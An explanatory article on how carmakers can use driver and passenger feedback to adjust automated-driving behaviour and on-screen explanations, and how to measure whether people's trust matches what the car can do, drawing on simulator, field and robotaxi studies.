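# Using human feedback to calibrate automated driving and its explanations over time

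## Driving policies, explanations and trust: what calibration means

In automated driving, hardware and software do some or all of a car's steering, braking and accelerating. Software determines much of the car's behaviour, so the maker can change that behaviour after the car has gone on sale. Feedback from people, whether deliberate or not, can help the maker decide what to change. People give feedback when they take over from the system, rate a ride, pick the better of two manoeuvres, or ask why the car braked. The maker can also use this feedback to correct the explanations on the car's screen. Trust calibration is the fit between how much a person trusts or relies on the car and what the car can do in the current situation. Improving that fit is a different aim from getting people to like the car more.

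### Who has to watch the road

Engineers usually sort driving systems by the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that the engineering society wrote with the International Organization for Standardization. Each level is best understood by the work it leaves to the human.

| Level | What the system does while switched on | Who watches the road | Who acts if it fails or reaches its limits |
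|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings or momentary emergency braking at most | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed, not both | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steering and speed together | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | All of the driving, in set conditions | System | A person who must be ready to take over |
| 4 | All of the driving, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | All of the driving, wherever a human could manage it | System | System |

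The driver's role changes most between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 system may hold its lane and speed for an hour without help, but the driver has to watch for and handle events it cannot recognise or respond to. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching but has to respond when the system requests a takeover. At Level 4, they no longer have to respond. The standard allows for an occupant who is asleep when the motorway ends, in which case the system has to stop the vehicle safely without them.

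Levels 1 to 4 work only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions for which the maker designed the system. SAE International gives slow stop-and-go motorway traffic as an example at Level 3. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip. The system's design determines the human's role regardless of what the human does, so a driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

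Both supervised and driverless systems are on sale or on the road. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is bringing a point-to-point driver-assistance system, which a person supervises, to the United States, starting with early access in some Californian cities in December 2026. Passengers in Waymo's driverless taxis, which Božović (2026) uses as the example of Level 4 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, don't supervise the driving.

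### The driving policy and the explanation

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of an automated car into perception, localisation, planning, control and management of the whole system. The driving policy is the part of the software that turns what the car perceives into a path and a speed. It determines how large a gap to leave, how early to brake, and whether to wait behind a slow lorry or overtake it.

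Suppose a car brakes firmly while passing a row of parked vehicles. Its roof sensors have detected a cyclist about to come out from behind a delivery van. The software predicts where the cyclist will be in two seconds, the driving policy selects a lower speed, and the controller applies the brakes. The road looks empty to the passenger in the back seat because the van hides the cyclist.

Omeiza and colleagues use "explanation" to mean information that gives all or part of the reason for an event in a form its audience can understand, whether text, speech or pictures. In an automated car, it might be a line on the screen that reads "Slowing for a cyclist behind the van." In their research review, *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) list this among the situations that call for an explanation, because the passenger cannot see the cause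 and may assume that the car had only its cameras to rely on. They also warn against explaining every routine action, because this would overload people and make the explanations less useful.

The maker can therefore respond to a complaint about the braking by changing the policy, so that the car slows earlier and more gently beside tall vans, or by leaving the driving alone and improving the message. Improving the message only helps if it is faithful, meaning that it names what influenced the car's action. If a false sensor reading caused the braking, a message about a cyclist would sound plausible but would mislead the passenger about why the car braked.

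### Trust and reliance

Most work on trust in automated cars takes its definition from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the car in control or looking away from the road. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. A driver may trust a lane-keeping system but leave it off because switching it on is a nuisance. Another might doubt the system but use it anyway at the end of a long shift. Behaviour alone is therefore a poor measure of trust.

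Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the automation can do in the situation, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust that falls short of it. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when a malfunctioning automated navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust tends to lead to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) applies both errors to driving. A distrustful driver keeps control even where the automation would drive more safely, while an overtrusting driver endangers other people as well as themselves.

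A single overall level of trust can hide the fact that someone may be right to trust a car on the motorway but wrong to trust it at roundabouts. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for the ability to tell such functions apart. "Temporal specificity" is the same ability applied to changes over time, as when trust falls along with the car's ability in heavy rain. They use "resolution" for how finely trust reflects differences in ability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the car can do changes trust only slightly, so an owner might barely notice a major improvement or fault.

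*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and frequent confusion between trust and reliance. "Calibration" also has two uses. Lee and See use it for a state, the match between trust and ability, while Omeiza and colleagues also use it for the process by which a person learns about a system and adjusts. The state is the better target for a maker, because a person can adjust a great deal and still end up with the wrong level of trust.

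People also bring some trust or suspicion when they first get in. Hoff and Bashir's model, which Tekkesinoglu and colleagues build on, separates three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust automation, which varies with culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the traffic, the weather, how the car is driving, and the person's own mood and attention at the time. Learned trust comes from experience of this car or similar technology, and from what the person has read or heard about it, including exaggerated advertising.

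People with a trusting disposition may not be the ones who overtrust automation. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7% for the others. This is only one experiment, and it did not involve driving, but it is a reason not to treat a trusting customer as careless. Situational trust does not always reflect the danger either. In a study that Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite, fog made no significant difference to drivers' trust in automated driving, although poor visibility can make a sensor fail.

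Because trust has these layers, the same low rating can have different causes. A wary person may give it after a faultless ride, and a trusting person may give it after a single hard stop. Only the second rating provides much information about the driving policy. According to Lee and See, trust between people depends mostly on general disposition when a relationship is new, and later more on experience. If the same is true of trust in cars, a new owner's first ratings reflect the owner's disposition more than later ratings do.

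### Two adjustments at once

While the maker adjusts the car to suit people, people also adjust what they expect of the car, whether or not anyone has planned for it. One study in Tekkesinoglu and colleagues' review found that drivers revise their trust quickly when a car clearly shows its limits. In another, with no change to the software, drivers trained in automated driving reacted faster in emergencies than untrained drivers, and their trust matched the automation better.

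Calibration becomes difficult when the driver's trust and the car's driving both change over time. For example, a driver might learn over several months that the car handles a certain roundabout badly, and always take over there. If an update fixes the fault, the driver has no way of knowing, so they keep taking over and now undertrust the car there. An update might also improve the driving nearly everywhere but make it worse on one slip road where the driver had good reason to relax. The driver would then overtrust the car on that road, even though their opinion of it hadn't changed.

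The two adjustments also make the evidence harder to interpret. A person intervenes by overriding the active system with a pedal, the steering wheel or a changed speed setting. If interventions fall after an update, the car may be driving better, or the driver may have stopped checking. Feedback drift is this kind of shift in a signal's meaning over months.

Tekkesinoglu and colleagues reviewed 135 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found a lack of discussion of how existing explanation designs would cope as vehicles evolve and users' needs change. They propose using users' responses to improve the explanations, adapting to local norms, and updating in small steps. They also warn that a system that keeps learning may seem inconsistent, which can damage trust, and may become unstable in ways that compromise safety. Manufacturers tend to release updates every several months to a year, and a vehicle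 may last 20 years, so a design that suits its first owner may become outdated during that time. The review's search was not meant to be exhaustive and stopped at 2023, so it doesn't show whether the gap remains.

### Why a better-liked car can be a worse one

Satisfaction, trust and safety often rise together, but not always. Suppose passengers on the street with the delivery van complain about the firm braking, and the maker responds by having the software wait for a more certain detection before it slows the car. Most of the sudden stops disappear. Ratings go up, and regular passengers trust the car more because it no longer lurches for no visible reason. But when there is a cyclist behind the van, the car has less room to stop. Safety has fallen while satisfaction and trust have risen, and using the feedback will seem to have worked until somebody gets hurt.

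Making the car more cautious also has problems. A car that crawls past every van may be safer for cyclists, but its passengers may decide it is incompetent. The safety gain is also uncertain. One respondent to a British government call for evidence suggested that an overcautious automated car could make nearby humans drive more aggressively.

### Whose feedback counts, and within what limit

Several groups could supply the feedback, and they know different things. A supervising driver sees the road and can intervene as soon as something worries them. A passenger in a driverless taxi feels the ride but may not be looking out of the window. Paid raters have time to replay and compare recorded or simulated manoeuvres, but the car never puts them in danger. Since vulnerability is part of Lee and See's definition of trust, a rater's judgement is better evidence about the driving than about trust.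 Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers bear much of the risk but usually have no way to give feedback.

Research has covered these groups unevenly. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues reviewed 135 papers, of which only 67 specified whom an explanation was for. Of those 67, 32 dealt with drivers, 8 with passengers, 7 with both, 16 with pedestrians and 4 with other vehicles. That leaves little research to draw on for driverless taxis, where everyone on board is a passenger.

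Feedback should be used only to choose among ways of driving that are already safe and lawful. One reason is that people outside the car don't rate the trip, so a passenger in a hurry may give a good rating to a car that passes cyclists closely. Another is that bad outcomes can be rare. A manoeuvre that causes a crash once in a hundred thousand attempts will probably collect thousands of good ratings before the first crash.

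A fixed safety limit prevents a path's popularity from outweighing its danger. Suppose a maker has no such limit and scores every path as *r* − *k*, where *r* is how much people like the path and *k* is its risk, each on some numerical scale. An impatient overtake with *r* = 9 and *k* = 3 scores 6, so it beats staying behind the lorry, which scores 5 with *r* = 6 and *k* = 1. If the maker first excludes every path that is unsafe or unlawful, and only then compares *r* among the rest, the overtake is ruled out however much people like it. It also matters that the maker sets the limit before seeing the ratings, because they could otherwise influence where it is set.

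British law offers a model of such a limit for cars that drive without supervision. Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can travel both "safely", to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The test depends on the place and circumstances of travel. It does not cover driver assistance, because it applies to travel that nobody is monitoring in order to intervene. The section was not in force when the Act became law. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation paper from June 2026, sets out ten draft principles for the standard, including obeying traffic law, staying within the vehicle's design limits, and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The minimum is the safety of a careful and competent human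 driver, which the department considers a higher bar than the average driver. In the same month, the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted international rules that also require vehicles to match or exceed a competent human driver's performance and to be monitored after deployment, according to UN News (2026).

"Acceptably" leaves room for judgement, and the Department for Transport found no clear definition of careful and competent driving in the responses to its earlier call for evidence. It also declined to set a numerical target, partly because early deployments in Britain will be too small to show with statistical confidence whether vehicles had met one. If the collision records of a whole fleet cannot show this, passengers' ratings cannot either. The draft principles cover only the driving, and the department left explainability to other parts of the rules.

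## Measuring trust against what the car can do

To find out whether a person's trust fits what the car can do, a maker needs to measure both how much the person relies on the car in particular situations and whether the car could handle those same situations without help. Most research on trust in automated driving measures only the person's reliance. It can show that trust rose or fell, but a rise is an improvement only if people trusted the car too little before.

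### A worked example

Suppose a driver commutes in a car with a Level 2 system and encounters 100 distinct situations on the way. The car can handle 90 of them, such as following steady traffic, but not the other 10, such as a lane that ends at roadworks. In each situation, the driver either relies on the car by leaving it in control or takes over. At baseline, the driver relies on the car in 88 of the 90 situations it can handle and in 7 of the 10 it cannot. The maker then changes the on-screen warnings, but not how the car drives, and measures the driver's reliance again.

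| | Baseline | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the car where it can cope | 88 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Takes over needlessly | 2 of 90 (2%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| Relies on the car where it cannot cope | 7 of 10 (70%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Choices that fit the car's ability | 91 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

At baseline, the driver's choice matched the car's ability 91 times, rightly relying on the car 88 times and rightly taking over 3 times. After the change, the total fell to 88, with 80 right decisions to rely on the car and 8 to take over. A maker that tracked only this total would conclude that the new warnings made calibration slightly worse, even though dangerous reliance fell from 70% to 20%. The total hardly reflects the danger because the car can handle most situations, so even a driver who never took over would score 90%.

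If relying on the car in a dangerous situation is *c* times as bad as a needless takeover, the weighted error total is 7*c* + 2 at the baseline and 2*c* + 10 after the change, so the change is worth making when *c* is above 1.6. On most roads *c* is probably far higher than that. Needless takeovers still matter, since a driver who brakes for no reason can surprise the driver behind, and one who keeps having to step in may stop using the system.

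Ten dangerous situations is also a very small sample. If the driver's habits had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap this wide, in either direction, about 7% of the time. The maker therefore needs more drivers, or a test route with more hard situations than an ordinary commute. It should also report the two kinds of error separately, because a route full of hard situations will distort any overall score.

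### Taking a baseline and repeating it

To set the baseline, the maker divides the operational design domain into kinds of situation, such as roundabouts in rain, and estimates how often the car copes with each from track tests, simulations and fleet records. When a driver takes over, the fleet records can't show what the car would have done. Engineers can estimate this by replaying the scene in simulation, but simulated traffic may not react as the real traffic would have.

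A fleet-wide crash rate is a good measure of general ability but can't replace this step. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. On this evidence, someone who refuses to ride because they think the cars crash more than people do is mistaken. But the figure averages over every street in four cities, so it can't show whether a passenger is right to be nervous at a particular junction.

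The maker then measures the person's trust and reliance in those same situations and records the car's software version. The maker needs more than one reading before an update, because trust tends to rise during the first drives even when the car stays the same. In Kraus et al.'s simulator, trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72 on a seven-point scale within a single session among people whose car never malfunctioned. A maker that measured trust on an owner's first day, sent out an update a week later and measured again could mistake such a rise for an effect of the update. Several baseline readings would show how fast trust was already rising. A comparison group that keeps the old software for a while would be better still.

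The questions also have to stay the same. Kraus et al. gave people longer questionnaires at some points of the drive than at others. At one of the longer ones, trust dropped slightly in some groups, including groups whose car had not malfunctioned. The drops were not statistically significant, but Kraus et al. suspected that the extra questions had made people more critical, and recommended asking the same items every time.

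### Questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask people about it. The usual instrument is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Acceptance and Trust* (Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues, 2023) used a German translation that scores trust and mistrust separately. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) object that the scale measures overall trust and cannot track changes from one situation to the next. They used six short statements about the scene a person had just watched, including "I trust the automation in this situation", and collected answers 21 times in a session of about half an hour.

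Researchers can ask about trust even more often if they ask fewer questions each time. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022), people in a simulator answered a single question on a scale from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. *TRUCE-AV* (2025) describes a dataset from two simulated driverless trips of 11 to 12 minutes each, during which people reported their trust in steps and their comfort continuously.

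Frequent questions during a trip can record changes in trust as they happen, but they would distract a driver who has to supervise a real car, and they may make people think about trust more than they otherwise would. A long form at the end of the trip avoids both problems, but the person then has to combine a smooth motorway and a frightening roundabout into one answer. For a car on sale, a reasonable compromise is to ask one or two questions about a specific situation soon after the trip, and to use the full trust scale only for the baseline and its repeats.

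### Behaviour

Takeovers, glances at the road and work on other tasks are evidence of reliance, and a car with a camera facing the driver can log them continuously without asking the driver anything. There is some evidence that glances also indicate trust. Ayoub and colleagues cite an experiment by Hergeth and colleagues in which people who checked the road less often while doing another task reported more trust. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) describes the same link but calls for further investigation.

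Glances are an ambiguous sign of trust. A driver may look away because they trust the car or because the phone rang, and a driver who watches the road closely may just be following the rules. Takeovers are ambiguous too, and they are rare in the situations that matter most. If the car cannot handle one junction on a driver's commute, and the driver crosses it twice each workday, the maker gets about 40 observations of that junction a month, all from one person.

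### Bodily signals

Researchers like to use heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements because they can record them without asking people questions or requiring a deliberate action. In a 2022 experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, 74 students played Tetris in a desktop simulator while a simulated Level 3 car drove through eight events that called for a takeover. Faults in the sensors or the simulator left 59 students for the analysis. In one group the car gave the right alarm every time. In another, four of the eight alarms were false, and in a third the car missed four of the hazards. Misses lowered average trust to 5.60 out of 10, compared with 7.97 in the group with correct alarms. Average trust in the false-alarm group was 7.70, not significantly lower than with correct alarms, so the researchers left that group out and trained models on the other two. The models used the previous 25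 seconds of signals to predict whether a person would rate their trust at 5 or above.

The best model was right 81.6% of the time and had an F1 score of 89.1%. The F1 score combines the share of the model's "trust" predictions that were right with the share of actual "trust" ratings it found. A program that ignored the sensors and always guessed "trust" would do almost as well, with 78.3% accuracy and an F1 score of 87.8%, because 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings were 5 or above. On equal numbers of high and low ratings, the model's accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals therefore carry some information about trust, but much less than the first two scores suggest.

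The same signal can also mean different things depending on what the person is doing. In this experiment, higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal, went with more trust, while an earlier driving study cited by Ayoub and colleagues found the reverse. They suggest that students who trusted the car were enjoying Tetris more. A model that had learned this pattern might mistake excitement about a phone call for trust in the car. Even a perfect prediction of trust would not be enough for calibration, because the maker would also have to know whether the car could handle what lay ahead.

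### How one session moves trust

Kraus et al. ran two simulator studies of how trust changes when a car fails. In the first, 31 people rode along a motorway in a Level 3 car, playing Tetris and rating their trust after each of seven automated overtakes. Early on, the car asked everyone to take over once, and trust dipped and then recovered. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them and stopped itself at the roadside. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after the next overtake. A second takeover request at the end lowered trust in both groups, and trust had not recovered when the session finished.

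By the last of the seven overtakes, trust in the car was 5.99 among people who had seen the malfunction and 5.72 among the others, a difference well within chance. That is reassuring for a maker worried about losing customers, but whether it is good calibration depends on how often the car would malfunction. If it would happen on one drive in ten, people who had just seen it arguably should have ended up more cautious, but if it would happen once in ten thousand drives, they were right to trust the car as much as the others did. The experiment had no such rate to judge their trust against, and the malfunction was mild.

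The second study had 47 people in four groups and no takeover requests. Two groups learned beforehand that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and practised the emergency stop. When the malfunction came, the informed group's trust barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67, while the uninformed group's fell from 5.60 to 5.13 before recovering. The warning had not significantly lowered trust at the start of the drive either, so carmakers may have less to lose from being open about faults than they fear. The evidence for this is thin, because only 12 informed and 11 uninformed people experienced the malfunction, and Kraus et al. tested each group's drop in trust separately instead of testing the difference between the groups.

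Recovery was slower in a larger online study. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) showed 239 people a recording of a simulated Level 2 car driving through ten junctions. Participants could press the space bar if they wanted to take over, and they rated their trust after each junction. At some junctions the car braked late and hard, which the researchers counted as low reliability. Among the 138 people whose routes suited the analysis, trust rose, fell sharply when the car first braked late, and then recovered more slowly than it had first risen.

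The average hid large differences between people. Liu and colleagues identified a "confident" group and a "skeptical" group. The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly and had more of it during the recovery. Models fitted to each group predicted trust and takeovers better than a single model for everyone. A maker that looks only at the average could see the same result from an update that reassures sceptical drivers as from one that makes confident drivers complacent.

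Ayoub and colleagues' 2021 experiment comes closer to measuring trust against ability, because the researchers set the car's success rate. To induce overtrust or undertrust, they first showed 42 students ten videos in which a simulated Level 3 car either succeeded every time or failed every time. The students then watched another 20 videos, in which the car failed once, four times or six times (95%, 80% or 70% accuracy). Each student saw all three rates, in sessions two days apart. Each video paused before the outcome to ask whether the student would take over, and students could change their answer afterwards.

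The students' stated trust adjusted quickly. Among those who had watched ten failures, it rose from about 1.6 to 3.3 after one more video in the 70% session. Whatever they had seen first, students trusted the 95% car more than the 80% car, and the 80% car more than the 70% car. The car's success rate, however, had no significant effect on how often their answers about taking over matched the car's outcome, or on how often they changed their minds. Students whom the first ten videos had led to overtrust gave matching answers more often, and those led to undertrust changed their minds more often.

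Ayoub and colleagues interpret the matching answers largely as reliance, but they count an answer as matching if the student would leave the car in control and it copes, or would take over and it fails. This is the overall fit from the worked example, and it has the same weakness. A student who never took over would match in 95%, 80% or 70% of the videos without judging any of them, so the overtrusting students may have scored higher only because the car usually coped. The study also measured behaviour through answers to a survey question, with nothing at stake, and the car failed only in bad weather, which may have given the outcome away. The experiment is still a good reason not to depend on questionnaires alone, because a driver may sincerely report trusting the car less after a fault and go on using it as before.

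#### A first drive in real traffic

Schwindt-Drews and colleagues measured trust on a German motorway, where thirty people who had never driven a Level 3 car drove a Mercedes-Benz EQS with Drive Pilot. The system could drive at up to 60 km/h when following another vehicle outside construction zones. It was active about five times per person, for an average of 3.2 minutes each time. Trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 out of 7, and mistrust fell from 2.55 to 2.03.

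This is a large rise, but the study did not compare it with how well the system drove, so it isn't evidence of calibration. A separate score for perceived safety rose only from 4.43 to 4.70, which could be chance. There were signs of both too little trust and too much. Nine people felt unable to turn away from the driving, although Level 3 allowed them to. Two others tried to change their seating position in ways that might have slowed a takeover. After using Drive Pilot, some participants let go of the steering wheel while the car's Level 2 system was on, until it warned them. The researchers could not tell whether these drivers overestimated the Level 2 system or had lost track of which system was active. The participants tended to like technology, so the rise might be smaller among people who don't.

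The opposite happened when the car drove badly. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) had 72 volunteers each take four simulator drives of about five minutes in a Level 3 car that began to follow the vehicle in front too closely. Only two of the drives included a message to brake when a collision was less than five seconds away. Among the 50 people in the analysis, the share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the session to 28% after it. A composite score that included trust averaged 4.66 out of 7 after drives with the warning and 3.90 after drives without it.

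The simulated car developed the fault on every drive, so it deserved little trust. But the questions before and after were about automated vehicles in general, and the volunteers trusted all of them less because of a fault in one. On the German motorway, a few minutes of competent driving in slow traffic had raised trust. In both cases people adjusted their trust to what they had just seen, which was a small and unrepresentative sample of what automated cars can do.

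### Weeks of driver assistance

Longer studies of everyday driving mostly track drivers' attention. *Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, an IIHS study, followed 20 volunteers who drove either a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90. Both cars had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance, and the Volvo also had Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring. The researchers recorded when drivers took their hands off the wheel, used a phone or operated the car's electronics. Drivers did these things more the longer they used the automation.

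IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, an account of this trial, reports that people were more likely to take both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but not when using adaptive cruise control alone. IIHS added that field tests had suggested a safety benefit from adaptive cruise control, while neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown a similar benefit from adding lane centring. Drivers were therefore letting go of the wheel with Pilot Assist, the feature with less evidence of a safety benefit. This compares reliance with ability only for whole features, and it cannot show which drivers let go in places where the car needed their input.

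Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) studied the same question with more drivers, again over four weeks, in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. Distraction and hands-off driving again became more likely over time. The pattern therefore isn't limited to the first 20 volunteers, although it still describes only the drivers' behavior.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), an American research charity, worked with the University of Utah on a longer study of Level 2 cars. Participants completed an experimental session, drove the car for six to eight weeks, and then repeated the session. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* describes how they also answered periodic questions about their trust in the technology. The researchers measured workload with a detection response task, in which people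 respond to a simple signal while driving. Slower or missed responses suggest that driving is taking up more of their attention. At first, drivers had a higher workload with the automation than without it, perhaps because they were watching the road more carefully. After about six weeks, they paid significantly less attention to driving under automation, at least on simpler roads.

This may be good calibration, if the drivers had learned that the car copes well on easy roads and were saving their effort for harder ones. Or it may be complacency, because a Level 2 driver has to supervise on easy roads too. To tell which, the researchers would need to know how often the cars went wrong on those roads, but the study's main findings are about workload and attention. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety also reports that the physiological measures were less sensitive than the behavioural ones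 and did not show the same pattern. A carmaker that used only physiological measures could have missed the change in attention.

These trials are long for this field, but a trial of four to eight weeks will often end before the car's next update. Few studies track both trust and the car's ability for even that long. The trials can show how people get used to one version of a car, but they are much weaker evidence on whether people notice that a new version is better or worse.

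### Driverless taxis and sleeping passengers

Research in driverless taxis is at an earlier stage. In *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had first-time passengers think aloud on real roads. *Users' Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (2026) examines how trust changes over a first trip. Studies of first rides cannot show where trust settles after fifty rides. Most Americans have not taken even one, according to the Pew Research Center figure reported in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, July 2026). Operators could follow regular passengers through booking records, but people who lost trust and stopped riding would disappear from the data, leaving those who were still satisfied.

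Passengers also give researchers less behaviour to measure, because they have no driving to take over. So far, the most obvious way they have shown reliance on the car is by falling asleep. Carlson and Lung (2026) reported in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* that Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there. Waymo's remote staff try to wake a passenger through the car's speakers, and call the emergency services if nobody responds.

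Falling asleep at the wheel of a Level 2 car is dangerous over-reliance, whatever the cause. Ayoub and colleagues cite sightings of people asleep at the wheel of Teslas as a reason to measure trust in real time. Sleep is an error at Level 3 too, because the driver could miss a takeover request. But a passenger who dozes off in a Level 4 car is relying on it in a way its design allows. A maker that counted closed eyes as over-reliance in all its cars would therefore misjudge the Level 4 passenger. Sleep is also poor evidence of trust at any of these levels, because tired people can nod off in cars they don't much trust.

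The Austin calls did expose one limit of the service, which is that a driverless taxi can take a sleeping passenger home but cannot shake them awake. One Los Angeles rider, Ditto Kasendar, woke to find firefighters at the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. The situations in a Level 4 baseline should therefore include the end of the ride and medical emergencies as well as driving.

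Kasendar came away more willing to use Waymo, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Whether his extra trust is justified depends on how well remote staff can tell a sleeping passenger from one who is seriously ill. Only about 3% of such 911 calls in Austin lead to a hospital trip, but when remote staff can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, the city's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack.

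## Collecting feedback and working out what it means

A carmaker that finds its drivers trust the car too much or too little needs feedback about particular moments of driving to work out what to change. The easiest feedback to collect is also the most ambiguous. The car logs much the same accelerator press whether the driver is in a hurry, has seen that the object in the road is only a plastic bag, or has caught the pedal by accident.

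### What each channel costs and leaves out

| Channel | Cost | Whom it reaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Very little, since the car can log them automatically | Drivers who are able to take over and bother to | The reason |
| Ride ratings | A few seconds of someone's time | Anyone on board, including passengers in driverless taxis | Which moment of the ride the rating is about |
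| Preference pairs | Raters' time, plus recording or simulating both paths | Whoever the maker recruits | Whether either path was good, and how it would have felt |
| Spoken comments | Seconds for the speaker, far longer for whoever labels them | People willing to talk to their car | Anything the speaker missed or forgot |
| Inferred emotion | Sensors, computing and some loss of privacy | Anyone the sensors can pick up | What the person was reacting to |

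Someone who intervenes was in the car and cared enough to act, but their action can be misread. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, describe a driver who pressed the accelerator four times while the car slowed for two successive drops in the speed limit. In the log, this looks like four requests to go faster, but the driver explained in a voice note that they wanted the car to slow down later and more smoothly.

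Ride ratings matter most for driverless taxis because passengers have no pedals to press. But a three-star rating could reflect a hard stop, a long wait at the kerb or the fare.

With a preference pair, a person sees two driving paths for the same situation and picks the one they prefer. Because the situation is the same for both, the choice reflects the driving more clearly than a star rating does. But the preferred path may still be bad, or even dangerous. To address this, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adds a second label that marks each of the two recorded segments as safe or unsafe. The paper covers general control tasks, not driving, but the format would suit a carmaker. A rater could mark an impatient overtake as both preferred and unsafe, whereas the single score that paid raters often give would blend the two judgements.

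People don't have to do anything for a carmaker to infer their emotions, but inferred emotion is the hardest kind of feedback to interpret. Ayoub and colleagues' model recognised trust from bodily signals only moderately better than chance, and the signals do not show whether someone was reacting to the car or to an argument in the back seat. A carmaker could more safely use such signals to choose which moments to ask people about.

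### Why drivers intervene

The most direct way to learn why a driver intervened is to ask them. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) did this in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* with Porsche employees, who each commuted in a test car for a week in south-western Germany. The car's Level 1 system controlled speed but left the steering to the driver. It used map data to slow down for bends, roundabouts and lower speed limits, and it followed any vehicle ahead. After each intervention, drivers handed control back to the system and recorded a voice note about what they had done, in what situation, why, and what they would have liked the car to do.

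The final data covered 17 drivers, 92.8 hours and 3,335 interventions, or one every 1.7 minutes on average. In the table below, each driver counts equally, so those who intervened most do not dominate.

| Reason | Share of interventions | What the maker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | Consider adjusting the driving, within safe and lawful limits |
| Wrong data from sensors or maps | 12.3% | Repair the fault |
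| Traffic the system was not designed to handle | 27.7% | Leave the driver to it, or build a new feature |
| Accidental | 2.3% | Discard |
| Unknown | 2.3% | Set aside |
| Other | 1.4% | Review individually |

Preferences and wrong data account for 66% of all interventions, and Schwager and colleagues conclude that drivers would not have needed to make these interventions if the system had had perfect data and had suited each driver. That target is too high, because many of these drivers intervened in order to speed. Speed adjustments on straight roads made up 25.6% of all interventions. In 64.1% of these adjustments, the driver raised the set speed above the legal limit, and in another 21% the driver pressed the accelerator to exceed it. The accelerator presses make up about 5% of all interventions, and both kinds of speeding together about 22%. In roughly another 7% of all interventions,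 drivers accelerated before reaching the sign for a higher limit. Without the speeding and the early acceleration, the avoidable share drops from 66% to about 37%.

A maker should not teach the car to speed, however clear the feedback is. The drivers in this case sped deliberately and repeatedly and explained why, and 15 of the 17 raised the set speed above the limit at least once. Tests of sincerity or consistency would not filter out this wish, so the maker has to fix a limit in advance. Drivers can still press the accelerator themselves, and they remain responsible when they do.

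The traffic interventions, by contrast, mostly showed well-calibrated trust. Nearly half were braking to give way, and about a quarter were braking at red lights. The system could do neither, and the drivers knew this and acted accordingly. A maker that counted every intervention as undertrust would wrongly treat these as a problem. Drivers who wanted the car to take a roundabout faster were not expressing distrust either, since someone can trust a car completely and still find it slow.

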